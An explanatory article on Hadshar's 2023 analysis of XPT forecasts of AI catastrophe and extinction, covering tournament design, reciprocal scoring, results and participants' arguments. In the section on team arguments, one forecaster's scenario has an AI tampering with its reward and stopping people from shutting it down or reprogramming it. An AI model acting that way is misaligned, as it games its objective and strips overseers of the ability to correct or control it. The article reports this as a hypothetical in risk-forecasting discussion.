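# Rose Hadshar's 2023 analysis of Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecasts on AI risk

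## The 2022 tournament and how it scored forecasts about 2100

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* in July 2023 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It examines what readers should conclude from the AI forecasts made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people estimated and argued about threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, put it at 0.38%.

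Nobody can check either number for decades, so a lot rides on how FRI obtained them.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a research group run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters. FRI had released the full results earlier that July in a working paper of about 750 pages, which Hadshar also co-wrote. Her post belongs to a series meant to make the paper easier to digest. FRI planned six posts on AI alone and later cut one (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 2023). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version, written for forecasting researchers. Hadshar is not one of its five authors.

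### Who took part

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. At the time, many people were citing a table of personal estimates of the risks to humanity from the philosopher Toby Ord's recent book, *The Precipice*. Karger looked for something more systematic and found a hasty conference survey and a few policy reports, according to the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

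In spring 2022 Phil Tetlock's research team advertised for participants in the tournament, then called the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, and a training module that had improved forecasting accuracy in a randomised trial.

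About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. FRI took more experts on AI than on any other subject because more of the questions concerned AI. The working paper lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in existential risk generally, 12 in biorisk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Karger calls this "in many ways a convenience sample". These experts wanted to spend four months forecasting and were not a random sample of their fields.

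Those five groups add up to 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Hadshar's introduction swaps the two figures, and so does the series page, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But a table in her post reports a median across 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80. The mistake doesn't affect any of the results.

Everyone in the tournament answered the main questions about every risk, so nuclear and climate specialists also gave estimates for AI. In Hadshar's AI table, "domain experts" means only the AI experts, 30 of whom forecast catastrophe and 29 extinction. The median extinction forecast is therefore one person's answer, the fifteenth of 29 ranked from lowest to highest.

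### Four rounds of forecasting

Karger's description of the format in the interview is consistent with the one in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), which used the tournament's pandemic forecasts.

Participants first submitted forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put them in online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Expert teams mixed specialisms, so an AI researcher might share a team with people who study pathogens. After discussion, members could revise their forecasts. In the third round, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two groups had to consider each other's arguments before forecasting again. In the last round, the merged teams looked at other teams' forecasts and discussions, and everyone could update again. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

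Participants made their own forecasts throughout, and teams never had to agree on one number. Each team jointly wrote a rationale summarising the arguments behind its members' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words of reasoning during the tournament. Avital Morris, who wrote the closing post of the series with FRI, says FRI expected debate to lead forecasters to converge on similar probabilities.

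Besides the big questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100, each participant got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. They could answer more, and a few answered all of them.

### What the two AI questions meant

FRI spent about six months on definitions. Karger had found that earlier writers used "AI risk" for anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, so their probabilities can't be compared.

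The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, which at today's population is over 800 million people. It defined AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the world population below 5,000. Each forecast covers the whole period up to its date, so a forecast for 2100 includes the risk up to 2030 and 2050.

These thresholds are demanding and exclude some very harmful outcomes. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but kept most people alive, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It would meet neither of FRI's definitions. A decline that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years wouldn't count as a catastrophe either. Anyone whose main fear is loss of control should therefore expect the XPT numbers to be lower than their own, even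 if they agree with the forecasters about AI.

Hadshar reports medians, following the working paper. People usually choose medians because a few extreme answers can change a mean a lot. If 29 people say 1% and one person says 50%, the mean is 2.6% but the median is 1%. The median doesn't show that one person was much more worried than the rest, which is a drawback when readers are interested in the disagreement.

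### What FRI paid for

Phil Tetlock's research team told applicants in its sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on the accuracy of their forecasts and the persuasiveness of their rationales.

Accuracy is easy to reward when the outcome will be known soon. FRI held money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Someone who believes an event is 30% likely minimises their expected penalty by reporting 30%.

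According to FRI's announcement, participants could also earn bonuses by both writing persuasive rationales and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

Karger points out that it's hard to make people care about a $10 bonus that depends on what happens in 2100. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could also never collect the bonus. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

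Hadshar lists incentives among the features that set the XPT apart from expert surveys, and calls its numbers the first incentivised public forecasts from superforecasters on existential risk from AI. But in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger explains that on the long-run questions FRI asked for participants' own beliefs without any incentive, and instead rewarded their predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. The working paper mostly reports the unrewarded beliefs, and the headline figures for 2100 are among them. Participants may well have tried hard anyway, out of interest or pride.

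### How reciprocal scoring works

On a long-run question, each participant gives their own probability and predicts what the superforecasters and the experts in that field will each say. Once everyone has answered, the organisers compare these predictions with each group's actual answer, and the people with the smallest errors get the best scores. The organisers can therefore score the question within days instead of waiting decades for the outcome.

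In an invented example, three people forecast the chance of some disaster by 2100. The superforecasters' median turns out to be 1% and the experts' median 4%. Each person's error is the sum of the squared distances from the two medians, in percentage points.

| Forecaster (invented) | Own estimate | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
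| Ines | 6% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Mei | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25 + 12.25 = 12.5 |
| Jonas | 1% | 1% | 8% | 0 + 16 = 16 |

Ines wins easily, though neither group shares her opinion. Her own estimate of 6% doesn't affect her score, which would have been the same if she had written 60%.

Why would anybody expect this to have something to do with the truth? The argument comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, who proposed a simpler version in which forecasters split into two independent teams and each person predicts the other team's median. Suppose the true value is θ, and each forecaster does some research and gets a noisy but unbiased reading of it. A forecaster who submits f then has the utility

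U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of effort. The best f is a weighted average of two guesses, one about θ and one about f̄. But if everyone else's readings also centre on θ, then my best guess about the average of their forecasts is the same as my best guess about the truth, namely my own reading. So I report it. A bigger prize also makes it worthwhile to do more research, which is something an organiser can't otherwise buy when θ is unobservable.

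The method's weakness is that forecasters can coordinate on an answer without doing the work. The 2021 paper gives the example of three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, but they would win the same prize if they all said zero and did no modelling. To rule this out, the paper assumes that at least one forecaster always does the work, that the others know it, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer.

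That last assumption fits the XPT badly, because superforecasters and AI experts were nearly a factor of ten apart on extinction after months of work. FRI allowed for a split by asking participants to predict each group separately, but a good score then shows that someone understands both groups, which is a different skill from knowing which group is right. The 2021 method also relied on a target group with a strong forecasting record. Karger explains in the interview that if you have to predict what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated topic, your best answer may be 50%. The superforecasters had such a record on short-range questions, but FRI chose the experts for their publications and work history.

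### Does predicting your peers go with being right?

Using reciprocal scores to decide whom to trust about 2100 also assumes that people who are good at predicting informed peers tend to be good at predicting the world. This is somewhat plausible, because both tasks are easier for people who know the evidence and notice which arguments others find convincing.

The best experimental evidence for the method is a study in the 2021 paper. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public (after exclusions) forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win money for being close to the real outcome, another for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no reason to be accurate. On the main measure, a standardised error where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people who aimed at the outcome, −0.52 for people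 who aimed at the panel and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two groups was well within chance. On a secondary measure that used the full range of each forecast, people who aimed at the panel did slightly worse than people who aimed at the outcome.

Over less than four weeks, on questions with plenty of data, paying people to predict good forecasters' answers worked about as well as paying them to predict actual outcomes. That supports reciprocal scoring as a way to motivate effort, but it doesn't establish that the people who best predict their peers' forecasts are the ones to believe about an unprecedented event 78 years away. Hadshar notes that reciprocal accuracy is associated with short-range accuracy, and that nobody knows whether the link extends to long-range forecasts. This matters because the participants with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower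 estimates of AI risk.

A group that shares an error can still score well, because the prize depends only on f − f̄ and not on θ. If everyone's reading is too low by the same amount, f and f̄ shift together and the gap between them doesn't change. In the invented example, Ines would have won even if the disaster's true probability had been 20%. Someone who had worked out that figure and assumed that the others had too would have come last by a wide margin.

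Private knowledge causes a related problem, because an AI researcher who knows something the superforecasters don't will score better by leaving it out when predicting their forecasts. Karger and colleagues answered this objection in 2021 by proposing large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. This works for a stray news article, but less well for expertise that outsiders can't evaluate or an argument that the other side has heard and rejected.

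FRI's researchers knew the method was unproven. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the design report that preceded the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) advised readers to treat such scores "warily, as imperfect proxies", and to trust them only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias or help to predict things that can be checked. The XPT was partly meant to test whether they do. The same people answered questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, so FRI can eventually check whether those who did well on the early questions, or who predicted their peers' forecasts well, also did well on the later ones.

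## What the July 2023 post reported and concluded

The AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both outcomes at all three dates. The medians below come from Hadshar's main table, and the last two columns compare them.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
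| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.62 |

At later dates, the two groups' forecasts are closer in ratio but further apart in percentage points. The multiple of 200 for 2030 probably doesn't mean much, since it compares one in 5,000 with one in a million, and few people have a feel for chances that small. The multiple of 37 for 2050 is more informative. The experts placed more than a third of their extinction risk for the whole period (1.1 of 3 points) before 2050, while the superforecasters placed about 8% of theirs there. If the groups disagreed only about how dangerous AI is, and not about when the danger arrives, the multiple would be roughly the same at every date.

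Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how often it expected an AI catastrophe to kill nearly everyone. The estimate is rough because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. For 2100, it is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, which is surprisingly close. So most of the eightfold gap on extinction comes from the gap on catastrophe, that is, from disagreement about whether AI would kill 800 million people at all.

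Some of Hadshar's summary sentences don't match her table. She writes that the experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was "around four times" the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction "around 10 times", but the medians give ratios of 5.6 and 7.9. She also describes the superforecasters' probabilities for AI risk as "1% or lower", which is true for extinction, but their median for catastrophe was 2.13%. The numbers in the table are therefore safer to quote.

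Hadshar also compares the forecasts with earlier estimates. The forecast on the website Metaculus was 1.9% for an AI failure that kills more than 95% of people by 2100. A 2008 conference survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave 5% for extinction, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Only one estimate she lists, James Fodor's 0.0005%, is below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

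The definitions vary a lot, though. For catastrophe, Hadshar uses an intermediate step in Carlsmith's argument. He gives 65% to advanced, power-seeking AI becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build it, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 65% to some deployed systems then seeking power in highly damaging ways. The product is about 14%. But Carlsmith's example of that damage is a trillion dollars, which is much less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

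### AI compared with nuclear war and other risks

The superforecasters' figures for other risks make their view of AI easier to interpret. Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe by 2120, so they cover more outcomes and twenty more years than the superforecasters' figures.

| Risk | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
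|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that fewer than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with almost one in five AI catastrophes. In the companion post on pathogens, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that both superforecasters and experts put biological risks last among the three man-made threats. FRI asked about biological risks in separate surveys, without discussion or written arguments, because it worried that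 participants would come up with dangerous ideas.

Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters "think AI is half as dangerous as nuclear weapons". That holds if danger means the chance of a catastrophe, but AI is the more dangerous of the two if it means expected deaths up to 2100. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a personal post by someone who had analysed the tournament data, calculates these deaths by multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities by projected populations. Up to 2100, catastrophes account for 22 million expected deaths from AI and 41 million from nuclear weapons, assuming each catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. Extinction accounts for 39 million from AI and 8 million from nuclear weapons. Adding the two counts some deaths twice, but the total for AI is still higher after correcting for that. Up to 2050, nuclear weapons account for many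 more expected deaths than AI.

Hadshar also writes that the superforecasters put extinction risk from AI roughly ten times above nuclear risk in 2050 and 2100, with nuclear risk ten times above non-anthropogenic risk, and that Ord agrees with these ratios though not with the absolute size of the risks. Her own figures don't bear this out. The superforecasters' AI figure is 3 times their nuclear one for 2050 and 5 times for 2100, while Ord's is 100 times. (For 2030 the superforecasters reversed the order and put nuclear extinction ten times above AI extinction.)

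Ord roughly agrees with the superforecasters about familiar dangers. His estimate for nuclear weapons is 0.1%, compared with their 0.074%, and the estimates for asteroids and similar risks are within a factor of about two. They disagree much more about new technologies, with Ord's estimate 26 times higher for AI and 330 times higher for engineered pathogens, though his broader definition may explain part of the difference on AI.

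### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| Outcome | All superforecasters | Best fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Best fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
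| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The five experts with the best reciprocal scores gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the median for all experts and below the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088%. If reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, which Hadshar calls plausible but unproven, these results are a reason to prefer the lower forecasts.

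With five experts, the median is the third-highest answer, so one or two different people could have changed the result a lot. Hadshar also cautions that superforecasters scored higher only at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know what their friends think.

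That explains why superforecasters beat experts, but not why the high-scoring experts were less worried than their colleagues. One possibility is that people's guesses about others' views are biased towards their own. An expert who thinks extinction very unlikely would then be more likely to guess that superforecasters think so too, and would score well because their own view matched the superforecasters'. The published medians don't show whether the high scorers benefited from this bias or had better judgement.

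### Where participants would spend money

Before and after the tournament, FRI asked everyone three questions about priorities. In the first, they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risk, and in the second, they assigned 100 new generalist researchers. In the third, they imagined that nobody was spending anything on preventing catastrophes and divided $50 billion.

AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve results, which cover two groups in two surveys. The exception was the superforecasters' answer to the $50 billion question after the tournament, when they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. So people who thought AI had less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century still mostly gave it the largest share.

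This is consistent, because the value of an extra dollar depends on how much risk it removes. For example, if one risk stands at 4% and is already well funded, another million dollars might cut it by only a hundred-thousandth of its size. If a second risk stands at 2% and hardly anyone works on it, the same money might cut it by a thousandth, which would remove fifty times as much risk. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded in this way. Answers to the $50 billion question support her reading, because participants were told to assume no existing spending, and AI got its smallest share there in both groups and both surveys.

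The wording of the questions may also matter. The $10,000 question asked about "X-risk" (existential risk), and the $50 billion question asked about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters ranked AI first for extinction and nuclear weapons first for catastrophe, so someone who funded the most likely threat of each kind would have given the same answers as they did after the tournament. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they had put AI first on the $50 billion question in the intake survey.

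Low probabilities can also justify a lot of spending. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* converts the superforecasters' 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 into about 300,000 expected American deaths. A 1% relative cut in the risk would avert nearly 3,000 of them. At $7 million per life and a 3% annual discount rate, that is worth $8.4 billion to the US government, or about $300 million a year. By the same method, a 1% cut in nuclear risk is worth $21 billion, so cutting AI risk is better value only if it costs less than 40% as much. The author calls the post unsophisticated and hadn't checked the calculations.

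### What the teams argued about

The teams' rationales partly explain the forecasts, since they include arguments for going above or below the team's median. Williams warns that forecasters contributed to these documents to varying degrees, and cautions against reading them as a complete record or a consensus. Hadshar sorts the arguments on AI into six disputes and treats two as central: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people.

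On timing, sceptics doubted that scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and data, would be enough to reach general intelligence. Several teams expected general intelligence to require at least one more fundamental breakthrough. They also pointed to bold predictions by people like the futurist Ray Kurzweil that hadn't come true. One team thought that hackers, hostile states and criminals would slow AI down by poisoning its training data or sabotaging its server farms.

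The other side pointed to systems such as PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, and AlphaCode, which writes code. One forecaster argued that most researchers ten years earlier would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022, and that it would take a lot of confidence to say progress was about to stall. This side was relying on recent forecasts of particular abilities, which had been too cautious, while the first side was relying on AI enthusiasts' predictions about general intelligence, which had often been too optimistic.

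The worried forecasters listed engineered pathogens, nuclear war, self-replicating nanobots, attacks on supply chains and technologies nobody has thought of yet as possible ways for AI to kill people. They added that a single careless developer might be enough to cause such a disaster. The sceptics replied that people, including several nuclear-armed militaries, would fight back, and that AI might help defenders as much as attackers. An AI that makes pathogens easier to design might also make vaccines easier to design, although producing enough doses would take time.

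The commonest objection to extinction was logistical, and it depends heavily on FRI's threshold of 5,000 survivors. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who don't need the rest of civilisation. Another argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons. If an AI killed everyone except those ten thousand uncontacted people, the extinction question would resolve as "no". (The threshold occasionally works the other way. One team thought the survival of a single isolated tribe would save humanity, but a tribe of a few hundred falls well short of 5,000.)

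The raccoon argument works against an AI that kills people because they threaten it, but much less well if people die as a side effect of something else. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Either change would reach people in the Sahara and Papua New Guinea without the AI having to hunt them.

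The objection is even weaker for catastrophe, because 90% of humanity can survive one. One team did apply it to catastrophe, arguing that killing even a tenth of humanity would take significant logistics. But a forecaster can fully accept the point about remote villages and still think an AI catastrophe is likely. This is another reason not to use the extinction figures to measure how safe the participants thought AI was.

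Some forecasters saw no incentive for AI systems to harm people. One team wrote that if AIs got involved in human affairs at all, they would more likely control people than destroy them, since people are a useful resource. It also asked why an AI would limit itself to the Earth when space has far more to offer.

The main reply, from the AI expert on another team, doesn't assume that AI is malicious. Developers train many AI systems to maximise a numerical reward. A capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to shut the system down or change its programming, so it could protect its reward only by stopping them.

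Hadshar lists only arguments in favour of sudden emergence. Several teams described AI that improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and quickly surpasses humans. One forecaster guessed that this would start after another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude of computing power, or equivalent gains in algorithms, a range too wide to narrow down the date much. Another team cited the language model GPT-3, which could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to.

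**Misalignment** means AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Optimists expected the growing field of AI safety to produce breakthroughs, and thought some AI systems could keep others in check. Pessimists answered that safety research was falling behind. One team cited a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this an isolated data point. Others worried that companies would chase short-term profit and that people would dismiss the threat because it seemed so strange.

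**Handing over control.** The teams contradicted each other most directly over nuclear weapons. One team saw no reason to give AI any control over them, arguing that nuclear warfare has built-in delays and that faster decisions would add risk without benefit. Another observed that militaries were already looking for faster ways to respond to a suspected attack, and it expected this to lead them to involve AI in the decision. Optimists thought governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous. Pessimists thought people would hand over critical systems for convenience and might have no time to react if progress was sudden.

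Hadshar doesn't report how many people accepted each argument or how far it moved their forecasts, so readers can't derive the 0.38% or 3% figure from the list. Many of the arguments, such as the difficulty of depopulating the Sahara, also apply equally to the superforecasters' and the AI researchers' estimates.

### The post's answer

To the question in her title, what the forecasts tell us about AI risk, Hadshar answers: "This is unclear."

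She gives two main reasons. First, it depends on when you already expect advanced AI. The superforecasters themselves more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when FRI asked them to assume that it arrives by 2070. Second, it depends on whose forecasts you trust. Averaging the two groups' medians with equal weight gives a 1.7% chance of extinction by 2100, and putting nine-tenths of the weight on the superforecasters still gives 0.6%.

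Hadshar finds little evidence for deciding how much weight to give different groups' forecasts. XPT participants spent longer on their forecasts than survey respondents and had to explain them. Superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but there is limited evidence that their accuracy carries over to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

Hadshar points out that deciding what to do about AI risk takes more than an estimate of its size. If nothing can reduce the risk, its size makes no practical difference. If very little money goes into reducing it, more spending may be worthwhile even if the superforecasters' estimates are right. For someone choosing a career, she thinks personal fit may outweigh the forecasts.

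## How participants and commenters explained the gap in 2023

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed before they began debating. In the first round, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%, according to Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The ratio between them fell from 12 to about 8, but Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because news during the tournament may have caused it.

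Why the groups started so far apart is a separate question from why months of debate changed so little. People who discussed the results in 2023 often treated the two questions as one, although an explanation such as participants' boredom mainly helps answer the second.

### Did the superforecasters just expect AI later?

Someone who doubts that powerful AI will exist before 2100 will give a low chance of it killing everyone by then, however dangerous they think it would be. The tournament had no question that separated beliefs about when AI would arrive from beliefs about how dangerous it would be, so FRI asked participants in a postmortem survey to assume that advanced AI arrives by 2070.

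It used two definitions of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Transformative AI (TAI) was defined by a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's tournament forecasts, so the first row below differs from the headline figures.

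| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Once everyone assumes the same arrival date, the ratio for 2100 falls to 6 using AGI or 3 using TAI. It would fall to about 1 if timelines explained the whole gap. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, timelines would account for about a fifth of the gap using AGI and half using TAI. In percentage points, the gap grows from 1.8 to 5 using AGI and to 2 using TAI.

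Even this comparison is uncertain because the two questions were worded differently. The tournament question was about the chance that AI causes extinction, but the postmortem question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "the probability of human extinction" and didn't mention a cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from all causes was also 1%. The apparent quadrupling of their forecast could therefore be due entirely to the broader question, though many respondents may have assumed that FRI still meant extinction from AI. The expert medians are also based on fewer than 25 people.

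The two groups differed less on timelines than on risk. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) reports that the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and the AI experts 20%. This difference, a factor of 1.5, is far too small to produce a ninefold gap in risk. For TAI, the medians were 3.8% and 15%, a factor of 4, which would account for a bit more than half of the gap.

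But the answers on TAI contradict each other. In the same survey, FRI asked whether world GDP would jump like that by 2100. The AI experts' median was 5%, a third of their median for the same event by 2070. The superforecasters were also inconsistent, giving 3% by 2100 and 3.8% by 2070. If the 2100 answers are the better ones, the groups differed by a factor of only 1.7.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, guessed that "something like half" of the disagreement about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would be this century. A commenter quoted this under Hadshar's post. McCluskey thought that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery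 how an AI could understand causality. This person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect.

McCluskey's half is a guess from his own conversations, and it covers how capable AI becomes as well as when it arrives. The TAI figures fit his guess, but the AGI figures don't. Karger, by contrast, told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups expected fast progress. The experts thought AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters thought it would by 2050. He saw much more disagreement about economic growth, citing a 25% chance of the GDP jump by 2100 from AI experts and 2% to 3% from superforecasters. In Hadshar's timelines post, the 25% is the median of just five AI experts, while the 5% from the postmortem survey came from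 23.

FRI contacted a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly hadn't changed their minds. If doubts about AI progress had been the main reason for the gap, those releases should have changed some minds, but the group was too small to settle the question.

### Who signed up, and who stayed

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has worried about AI for years, so one commenter under Hadshar's post suspected that FRI had over-sampled worried experts. The commenter thought earlier surveys had this problem too. Only 17% of the researchers contacted for a 2022 survey had replied, and the commenter expected the median to drop if everyone answered.

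The 42% covers experts in all fields. If it also held for the 29 AI experts who gave extinction forecasts, about 12 of them would be attendees. In the extreme case where those 12 gave the 12 highest answers, removing them would shift the median from the fifteenth-lowest answer to the ninth-lowest. The published medians don't show how far apart those two answers were.

Karger answered that selection could also have narrowed the gap. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do crossword puzzles. If many others felt the same, a fuller sample would have shown a wider gap. He was also reassured that his experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, though this comparison helps only if those surveys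 didn't attract the same sort of people.

Another commenter looked at dropout, which was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The commenter reasoned that spending months on a forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for superforecasters but a strange choice for an expert with a day job. Perhaps the experts who stayed were therefore unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a third group, such as academics who work on unrelated subjects.

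Dropout can't have affected the headline numbers much, because FRI's table has catastrophe forecasts from 30 of the 32 AI experts. Either almost none of them left, or FRI counted the forecasts of those who did. Openness could still have influenced who applied.

The nuclear forecasts are a better test of whether the two groups differ in a way that isn't specific to AI. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. That ratio is almost the same as for AI, and AI timelines can't explain it. Both gaps would make sense if people tend to study the dangers they already find alarming, or if specialists in each field know about dangers that generalists miss. About 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, but those hours could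 reflect prior worry, learning or both.

Karger also found that people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others. This could be because they generally see the world as fragile, but he points out that the risks themselves may be linked, for instance if AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

Some people preferred the more cynical explanation that experts on a danger need it to be large to keep their jobs. Another commenter replied that AI developers have just as much reason to play the danger down, so no one can decide which estimate to believe by looking at motives alone.

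### Anchoring on earlier estimates

FRI gave participants background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The commenter who raised the selection problem thought that the experts were subconsciously afraid to stray far from 5%, and that superforecasters were better at resisting this kind of influence and noticed that most of the estimates came from one community.

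FRI's survey of the general public provides evidence that anchoring can matter. Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, and 2% for extinction from AI. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and had them answer in odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

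Those numbers may not be useful measures of what people believed. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the smallest reference probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked a number to express that. Karger also recalled Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, calling herself an optimist about AI and putting the chance that it wipes out humanity at perhaps 15%.

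Reference points can help as well as mislead. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But there is no known frequency of human extinction to check answers against, so it's hard to say which of the public's answers the examples improved.

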